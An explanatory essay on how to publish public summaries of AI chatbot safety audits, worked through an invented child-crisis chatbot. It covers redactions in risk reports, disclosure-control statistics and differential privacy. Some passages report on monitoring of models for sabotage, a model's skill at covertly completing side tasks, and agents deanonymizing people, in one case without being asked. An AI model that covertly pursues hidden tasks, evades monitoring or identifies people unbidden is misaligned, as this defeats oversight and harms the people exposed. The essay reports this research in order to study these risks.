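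Long reports also did not satisfy the people best placed to use them. In *Civil Society Responds to DSA Risk Assessment Reports* (2025), a group of civil society organisations complained that the first round of companies' own risk assessments, which appear alongside the audits, gave too little data to show whether safety measures worked. For example, a company could describe a crisis filter at length without saying how often it fails.

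**New York City's hiring-tool law** takes the opposite approach and requires a short document with numbers in it. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The employer then posts the rates, the number of applicants, the source of the data, and the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use. It also posts an impact ratio for each group:

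impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a low one and still comply. Many US employers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published report is exempt or breaking the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may have similar ratios, but employers with worse results also had more reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

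The city was not checking closely either. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Enforcing a publication rule requires someone to keep a list of who must publish. California's Attorney General will have the summaries that operators submit, but it's less clear how the office will notice when an operator doesn't submit one.

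For a safety duty, the summary should give the failure rate, because a ratio of success rates can hide a large disparity. Suppose the invented chatbot refers 98% of suicidal children who write in English and 90% of those who write in Spanish. An impact ratio based on referrals would be 0.92, well above 0.8. But 2% of the first group and 10% of the second get no referral, so a child writing in Spanish is five times as likely to go without one.

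### When the conclusion rests on evidence readers cannot see

Even a good publication rule leaves some evidence private. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that it does not publish everything it knows about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants outside evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. Readers then have to decide how much to believe those conclusions when they can see only part of the evidence.

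The best test case is the review that Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published on 20 October. They read Anthropic's internal report on the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their makers' intentions. Like the company's, their best guess was that the risk as of July was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

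The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an appendix on how the company monitors its models, including a section on the "important limitations" of that monitoring. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have known that the monitoring had weaknesses, but would have underestimated them. The reviewers correct this without revealing the withheld examples, by reporting that the examples made them view the monitoring less favourably. Readers would have learned almost nothing from "Some information has been withheld", since they could reasonably have assumed that the information was reassuring or made no difference.

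The same review shows how a true statement about redactions could mislead. Anthropic redacted nothing in the review itself, but it had already withheld material from the report under review. A hurried reader could take the lack of redactions to mean that nothing was missing. An auditor's summary should describe cuts to the auditor's report separately from cuts to the documents it relies on.

#### Judging the redactions

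METR already had a more systematic method, which it had applied to an Anthropic risk report from 2025 and used again in March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to bring about a catastrophe through sabotage. The public version had five redactions, and METR, which had read the full text, judged them by four criteria:

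- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the stated reasons were right.
- **Balance:** whether the company's legitimate interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing.
- **Materiality:** whether anything removed bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had marked four of the passages as intellectual property and one as a public safety matter. METR mostly accepted these labels, but found that one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and that the fifth was redacted partly for operational security. It thought that publishing the passages would do the company some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding, although some of the information in one of them could have been published with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.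 An account like this is useful to readers, and would take up about half a page in a child safety audit.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public report. Unlike redactions, facts left out of the report are invisible to readers. To address this, METR labelled the points where private answers had changed its mind. In one case, it had criticised Anthropic for not explaining why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. The company explained privately, and METR withdrew the criticism. Readers know that METR found the explanation adequate, but they cannot judge it for themselves.

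In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on the model's skill at secretly completing suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less skilled than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. An auditor who could only mark the answer "material" or "not material" could not have reported both effects.

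A general statement can work when there is less to explain. In its report on four companies' internal models, METR said in one sentence that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Such a sentence is short enough for any public summary, but readers must trust the auditor's judgment of what is important.

#### Accurate words that lose information

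A summary can also mislead without withholding any fact outright. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

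The public wording accurately reported the central estimate, but a reader would picture something like 1.5 and would not guess that the company itself thought two was possible. The operator of the invented chatbot could do the same with its test results. "Our failure rate was below 2%" fairly describes 12 failures in 1,000 conversations, but those conversations came from 50 repeated scenarios, so the true rate could be as high as 3.8%.

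If a public summary leaves out evidence, it should state what kind of evidence is missing, who withheld it and why, which conclusions depend on it, and whether it made the auditor's judgement more or less favourable. The auditor of the invented chatbot, for example, could write this without revealing anything about any child: "The operator removed descriptions of four incidents to protect users' privacy. Those incidents led us to rate the crisis filter as less reliable than the published test results suggest."

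If a conclusion rests almost entirely on withheld evidence, auditors should state in the summary that readers have to take it on trust. This problem is worst for behaviour that is hard to measure. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Auditors can report a referral rate in one line, but they need to explain their reasoning for a judgement about loss of control, because two competent auditors could see the same withheld evidence and disagree.

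### The minimum contents of a useful summary

The table lists eight items that would let a reader judge the audit of the invented chatbot, filled in with its invented figures. Whether a count as small as nine is safe to publish is a separate privacy question.

| Item | Example entry | What a reader could not tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | The phone app for child accounts, release 1,412, with the crisis filter on | Whether the audit covered the product their child uses |
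| Dates | Tests from 4 to 22 September 2028; real conversations from August 2028 | How many changes the operator has made since |
| Criteria | The name of a crisis service in the child's country, and a way to reach it, within two replies | Whether "talk to an adult you trust" counted as a pass |
| Access | Ordinary test accounts and real conversations, read at the operator's office; no training records or model internals | Which problems the auditor had no chance of finding |
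| Methods | 50 scenarios run 20 times each; clinicians read all 500 conversations that a classifier flagged among 100,000 chosen at random | Whether the tests resembled real use |
| Results | Tests: 12 failures in 1,000 (1.2%; 95% interval 0.4% to 3.8%). Real use: 9 in 301 (3.0%; 1.6% to 5.6%), and possibly much higher once missed cases are included | How often children go without a referral, and how sure the auditor is |
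| Exceptions | The release procedure does not state what crisis-test result is good enough; the operator has not yet fixed this | Whether the failures are likely to continue |
| Redactions | The operator removed two passages on how the filter works, as trade secrets; neither affected the conclusions | Whether the missing parts matter, and who decided to remove them |

This summary would fit on one page, with the auditor's overall conclusion at the top for parents who read no further. None of its entries would help a competitor build a better crisis filter or anyone bypass the audited one.

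Operators would probably most like to soften the exceptions, though some companies do report them. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and revised one of its risk ratings for the worse. Readers had to look for that disclosure in a 186-page report. It would be hard to miss in a one-page summary, so the entry for an exception should always give the length of the lapse and say whether it is over.

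The auditor should write the summary, or at least publicly confirm that the operator's version is fair. SB 1119 does not prevent this, and an operator with a good result would gain credibility from it.

An operator with a poor result has strong reasons to publish less. If 5,000 children a month express suicidal thoughts to the invented chatbot and 3% get no referral, that is 150 children. If a court treated every missing referral as a negligent violation, penalties could reach $750,000 a month at the act's maximum of $5,000 per affected child. A lawyer would advise that operator to post the three vague sentences, and many lawyers would give the same advice to operators with much better chatbots. Few operators are likely to publish a failure rate until the law requires all of them to do so.

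## Publishing results without exposing users

Parents need to know that nine children told the invented chatbot about suicidal thoughts and got no helpline number, but nobody outside the audit needs to be able to identify the children.

An operator or auditor may have four reasons to withhold part of a report: users' privacy, trade secrets, security, and keeping the tests secret from the people who train the chatbot. Suppose the operator of the invented chatbot removes one page before publication. If the page explains how engineers built the crisis filter, the reason is trade secrecy. If it lists the words that trigger the filter, the reason is security, because a user could avoid those words. If it prints the test scenarios, the auditor may want it removed too, since the operator could train the chatbot to pass them. Removing the page protects a user's privacy only if it comes from a child's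 conversation.

Companies often cite trade secrets and privacy together, as Goyal and colleagues note. GovBuddy's text of SB 1119 allows redactions to the Attorney General's copy of the report to protect trade secrets and individual privacy, but cybersecurity and public safety justify only restrictions on how the auditor handles documents. An operator that wanted to hide the filter's trigger words from the Attorney General would therefore have to argue that they are a trade secret.

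Privacy is rarely a good reason to withhold scripted tests, because the auditor's 1,000 test conversations contain nothing written by real users. The exceptions are scripts that reuse the opening of a real conversation and replies in which the chatbot repeats personal information it learned from someone else. Keeping the tests unknown is usually a better reason to withhold them, but it no longer applies once the auditor retires a scenario.

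### How a conversation identifies its author

Suppose one of the nine children wrote that she wanted to disappear after the regional gymnastics final, and mentioned a brother at the same club and a new stepfather who is a vet. Software that masks names would find nothing to remove, but her teammates would know at once who she was. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), official guidance for British statisticians, calls this spontaneous recognition, which can happen when a friend or colleague isn't trying to identify anyone.

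Strangers used to need skill and time to identify people in data released without names. In 2006, AOL released users' search histories and Netflix released film ratings, both without names, and outsiders identified some of the people in each. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do similar work. An agent running on GPT-5 received two of a person's film ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person's record among 1,000. It succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the method originally used on the Netflix data. Another agent, which could search the web, identified ten people from 40 AOL search histories. The researchers had chosen those 40 because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so the 25% success rate does not apply to ordinary users.

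Agents sometimes identify people without being asked. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, the user asked only for an ordinary analysis of two sets of records, and Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous person to a name in 16 of 20 cases. A researcher who asked an agent to look for patterns in published crisis chats might be given a child's name.

Interviews resemble chat records more closely than film ratings do. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and matched six of them to that work. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection,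 though they could not fully verify the matches. They also tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real identities they knew. After they removed names and links from the profiles, the agent identified 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and each profile cost $1 to $4 to process.

Scientists and forum users who link to their own CVs are unusually easy to identify. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is a better guide to a mixed collection, although it leaves out anyone Wen and Li identified but could not confirm.

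Chat records carry a different risk, which is that someone who already holds a person's named chats could recognise that person's later anonymous ones. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar named ones. At a setting that wrongly accepted 10% of unknown users, they linked at least one conversation to the right person for about 10% of users in WildChat, a collection of general chats in which half the conversations contained 45 words or fewer from the user. The figure was 50% to 75% for SWE-Chat, a collection of programming sessions, but there were only about 30 users to match.

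This method requires a store of conversations linked to named users. A classmate would not have one, but another chatbot company could use the method if the child also had an account there.

A conversation may reveal a user's age, gender or country even when nobody can name the user. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the donated messages. After the researchers removed messages in which people described themselves, a model still inferred country with a score of 0.86 out of 1, gender with 0.76 and age group with 0.51. The model misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly infer the age group of anyone aged 45 or over.

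Wrong identifications can also do harm. In Wen and Li's tests, the attacking model sometimes had the right name in its search results but did not choose it, and in 82% of those cases it named another specific person. If that happened with a published crisis chat, people might believe that a child who had never used the chatbot was suicidal.

None of these studies was about children, who have fewer public web pages for an agent to search. For now, classmates and relatives probably pose a greater risk to a child than strangers with an agent do. But agents will improve, and a transcript published in 2028 will still be online when the child is 25 and has a public career.

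### Masking, paraphrase and consent

Wen and Li also measured how well common defences work. They had a model write interviews for 822 people who had identified themselves on Reddit, using public facts about each person. They removed direct identifiers, then asked AI agents to name the person. The five best agent configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. They then altered 143 interviews in which at least one agent had identified the person, and tried 12 agents on each version.

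| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average share identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names, places and similar terms masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Identifying phrases removed by a model trained to find them | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The averages include weak agents, but a publisher has to worry about the strongest. After masking, the best agent still identified 85% of these people. Adding false details prevented all the agents from identifying the person in only 44 of the 143 interviews, partly because some agents treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also make a document less useful as evidence. A system instruction not to identify anyone cut the average to 21.6%, but a publisher can't rely on such an instruction because whoever runs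 the agent writes its instructions.

Pham and colleagues found even less benefit from rewriting. Neither changing the messages' style nor replacing identifying terms made much difference to how many users they could link. One successful match is enough to expose a person, so a defence has to work on every conversation that person wrote.

An auditor of the invented chatbot could write a new example instead of editing a real one. The auditor should keep only the feature that caused the failure and invent everything else, because synthetic text can still identify people. All of Wen and Li's interviews were synthetic, and the best agents still named the real person behind nearly half of them. In the gymnast's conversation, the chatbot missed a wish to disappear because it came in the middle of a message about something else. The new example might be a child who asks for help with a volcano project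 and adds, "not that I'll be here to hand it in". The auditor can send that to the chatbot and, if the chatbot fails again, publish the exchange as a scripted test.

A colleague who has seen the nine real conversations should then try to guess which one inspired the example. If the guess is right, the auditor has kept too much detail. Sometimes the feature itself is distinctive, like the code of shapes and colours that one user of the mental health chatbot Ash invented. Anyone who knew the code would recognise the user, so the auditor could say only that the chatbot missed an indirect message.

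Consent may not solve these problems. Anthropic told Li that its interviewees had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li doubts that the interviewees understood how easily someone could identify them, since the script for one group of interviews promised that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

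Consent is an even weaker basis for publishing a child's crisis chat. The operator would have to ask the parents, which might reveal what the child had hidden from them. The conversation may also describe a friend or an abusive relative who has not consented. A family that has already chosen to speak publicly is in a different position, but an auditor should not seek out such families.

### Small cells

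Totals are much safer than transcripts, until someone divides them. This table splits the nine missed referrals by age and language, with invented figures.

| Age | English | Spanish | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 to 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 or 17 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Every nonzero cell counts one or two children. A stranger could not find one Spanish-speaking 11-year-old among a million accounts, but a teacher who remembered a pupil having a frightening few weeks might, if the summary also gave the month and county. According to the British guidance on administrative data, also from the Government Analysis Function, the risk grows as the number of people who could be in a cell shrinks. For very sensitive subjects, the guidance treats any count of one or two as unsafe. A count of two is a problem because each person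 can subtract themselves and learn about the other.

The guidance on disclosure control recommends merging categories first. With only two age groups, under 13 and 13 to 17, the table would have cells of 2, 1, 4 and 2, so three of the four would still be too small. The auditor would have to drop language, leaving 3 younger children and 6 older ones, and readers could no longer see whether the chatbot serves Spanish speakers worse. The auditor can use the scripted tests to check that instead, because their results can be broken down by age, language or anything else without exposing a child.

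If a table hides only its small cells but still shows the totals, readers can work out the hidden numbers by subtraction. Statisticians therefore hide other cells too, a practice called secondary suppression. In an example from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, a table of smoking habits hides the small number of people who never smoked. It also hides the running totals from that row onwards, because readers could use them to work out the missing number.

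Organisations disagree about which counts are too small to publish. An archived CMS rule forbids showing any count below 11, or any percentage that would reveal one. Duke's *Cell Size Suppression Requirements*, a university's list of rules for health data, includes several other providers that hide counts from 1 to 10. The auditor could not publish the 9 under such a rule, or the 3.0%, because 9 is the only count out of 301 that rounds to 3.0%.

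Ritchie (2022), writing in *Transactions on Data Privacy*, argues that there is no statistical case for a minimum of exactly ten. People use ten because it is a memorable round number and others use it. The main reason to set any limit above three is to make it harder to learn about someone by comparing two tables.

### Comparing two releases

Safe Researcher Training (2025), a course for people who work with confidential data, shows how comparing two tables can reveal information about one person. The first table counts 150 people by age and social class, and the second counts only the 116 who do not have diabetes. No cell in either table is below 7, so both would pass a minimum cell count of five. But the first shows 11 people aged 65 or over in the higher social class and the second shows 10, so exactly one of them has diabetes. The course says the problem has no theoretical solution and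 suggests higher minimums.

The same thing could happen to the invented chatbot's summary without anyone dividing the figures. Suppose the operator posts "9 of 301". A month later, one family asks the operator to delete their data, and the corrected summary says "8 of 300". A neighbour who had heard about the request would know that the family's child had expressed suicidal thoughts and got no referral. If the corrected summary said "9 of 300" instead, it would still reveal the suicidal thoughts.

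SB 1119 does not appear to rule this out. The act requires an operator to keep a child's conversations and account for three years only if the operator has alerted a parent to an imminent threat or knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The chatbot missed these nine children, so in most of their cases the operator would probably have neither sent an alert nor known of such harm.

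The operator can avoid the problem by deleting the conversations and leaving the published total unchanged. It should freeze the figures on one date and use them in every document, including the summary it sends to the Attorney General. If the auditor finds a mistake that changes the total, the correction should wait until it can include several changes, unless the mistake is large enough to mislead parents. Future audits should keep the same age groups, because even a small change, such as moving from "under 13" to "12 or under" with a different cut-off date, lets readers subtract one audit's figures from another's.

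### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from such comparisons by adding random noise to each published figure. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The method has a privacy setting, ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives more protection. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of the data that are identical except that one person is missing from D′. A method M meets the definition if, for any set of results S:

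Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no published figure can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a child's data as without it. Suppose the neighbour thought there was a 10% chance that the child was among the nine. After seeing a figure with this much noise, the neighbour could reasonably raise that estimate to 23% at most. The exact figures would raise it to 100%.

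One common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its scale, b, is the most that one child can change the count, divided by ε. The noise is larger than t, in either direction, with probability e^(−t/b). Setting that to 5% gives:

t = b × ln 20 ≈ 3b

If each child contributes one conversation, b is 1 at a setting of 1, and the noise moves the count of 9 by no more than about 3 in 95% of releases. The published figure would therefore usually fall between 6 and 12, or 2% to 4% of the 301. Sampling error alone gives a wider range, 1.6% to 5.6%, so the count is still usable with the noise added.

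The total of 301 needs noise as well. If the operator published noisy versions of both 9 and 301, each missed child would affect both figures and get half the protection. It would be better to publish noisy counts of the 9 children without a referral and the 292 with one, because each child would then affect only one figure.

But if one child can contribute 20 conversations, b rises to 20 and the range widens to about 60 either way. The operator might then publish a worthless figure, such as 55 or minus 40. The auditor could instead keep one randomly chosen conversation per child. That brings the range back to about 3 either way, but the count no longer shows whether the chatbot failed the same child repeatedly.

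Auditors can also reduce the noise by protecting each conversation separately instead of all of a child's conversations together. NIST's *event-level privacy* entry defines this as comparing databases that differ in one event, such as a transaction. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a thesis by Desfontaines, describes how Facebook used a version of it to release data on the links people shared. Facebook chose the noise so that 99% of users got a stated level of protection, and the most active 1% got less. This is the wrong compromise for a crisis audit, because the children who write most often may include those in the most trouble. If a child has 20 conversations, each protected at a setting of 1, the overall setting is 20, and the limit rises from 2.7 to nearly 500 million, which gives the child practically no protection.

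Settings also add up across releases. If the operator published a new noisy figure about the same children every month, the settings would total 12 after a year, and readers could average the figures to remove most of the noise. Adding noise would not make the table by age and language useful either, since parents can learn nothing from a count of 1 that might move by 3. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, is meant to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy, including a vendor's promise that nobody could ever be re-identified. An auditor who reads "differentially private" in a company's report should ask what the setting is, what it protects and how many releases it covers.

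An exact count that never changes is probably safe enough for one summary of a chatbot this large. Adding noise to the counts becomes worthwhile if the operator wants to publish figures every month or let researchers query the data themselves.

### What to publish

The table applies these points to the main kinds of audit evidence. "In aggregate" means as a total for the whole chatbot or for groups large enough to pass the checks on small cells.

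| Material | How to publish it | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rates in scripted tests | As they are | They describe no real child, even when divided by age and language |
| Transcripts of scripted tests | As they are, once the auditor has retired the scenario | Remove any detail borrowed from a real child, and any instructions for self-harm |
| Prevalence of suicidal thoughts | Only in aggregate | A figure for one school or town could point to a pupil |
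| Missed referrals in real use | Only in aggregate | Fix the total on one date |
| Transcripts of real conversations | Not at all | Masking and paraphrase leave too much |
| Descriptions of real incidents | Only in aggregate, by type of failure | A newly written scripted example can show how the failure happens |
| Names of staff | Not at all, for engineers and reviewers | Give the job title of the person responsible; the lead auditor should sign by name |
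| Exceptions in controls | As they are | Delay details of a security weakness until the operator has fixed it |

Companies are most likely to be tempted to publish too little in the prevalence entry. A July 2025 version of SB 243, an earlier California bill on companion chatbots, would have made operators report each year how often they detected suicidal thoughts. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), the reports could not include any identifiers or personal information. An operator with a million child accounts could easily meet that requirement. A small operator that reported "1" would include no identifiers either, but a family might still recognise the case. The bill also counted detections rather than children, so one child who wrote about suicidal thoughts every night could account for 30 detections in a month.

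Incident descriptions are the hardest material to leave out of a report, because they help readers understand what a failure means better than a rate such as 3.0% does. But the details that make a description convincing are mostly the ones that identify the child involved.

### The invented chatbot's public summary

An auditor could tell parents what they need to know in about 150 words:

> **Does the chatbot refer children in crisis? Independent audit, October 2028**
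>
> The operator must refer every child who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and it does not yet do so. The auditor tested release 1,412 of the phone app in September 2028 with 1,000 scripted conversations covering 50 situations. In 12 of them, the chatbot gave no proper referral (1.2%; likely range 0.4% to 3.8%). Clinicians also read real conversations from August 2028 that software had flagged, and confirmed suicidal thoughts in 301. In 9 of these, the child got no proper referral (3.0%; likely range 1.6% to 5.6%). The software misses some cases, so the true rate may be much higher. These figures will not change if families delete their data. The operator still has no rule on what crisis-test result a new version must achieve. It removed two passages about its filter from the full report as trade secrets, but neither affected these conclusions. The auditor did not see training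 records.

The test results are exact. The auditor could also link to the rates by age and language and to a few retired transcripts, so that parents can see a failure for themselves.

The 9 is also exact, although many health-data rules would forbid it. An advantage of those rules is that nobody has to judge each case, and an operator that has agreed to one must follow it. Here, though, "fewer than 11" could mean one missed child or ten, and an operator would welcome that ambiguity. The exact number adds very little risk because the summary gives no age, language, place or story for the nine, and readers have no list of whose conversations the auditor sampled.

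The summary leaves out the estimated prevalence of suicidal thoughts. That figure would be safe to publish, but it needs a paragraph on classifier errors, so it belongs in the longer report. The summary also doesn't name any engineers, because the company is responsible for the missing release rule and naming someone would only make them a target for angry readers.

The last sentence may puzzle some readers, but it prevents the comparison that would expose a family. It may also reassure parents who want to delete a child's data but worry that someone will notice.

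A chatbot with far fewer users would need a different summary. Suppose an operator serves 2,000 pupils in one school district, and clinicians find four children with suicidal thoughts, one of whom got no referral. If the auditor published "1 of 4", people at the schools could try to work out who that child was. The auditor should publish the test results in full, say that there were too few real cases to report safely, and give the actual numbers to the regulator.
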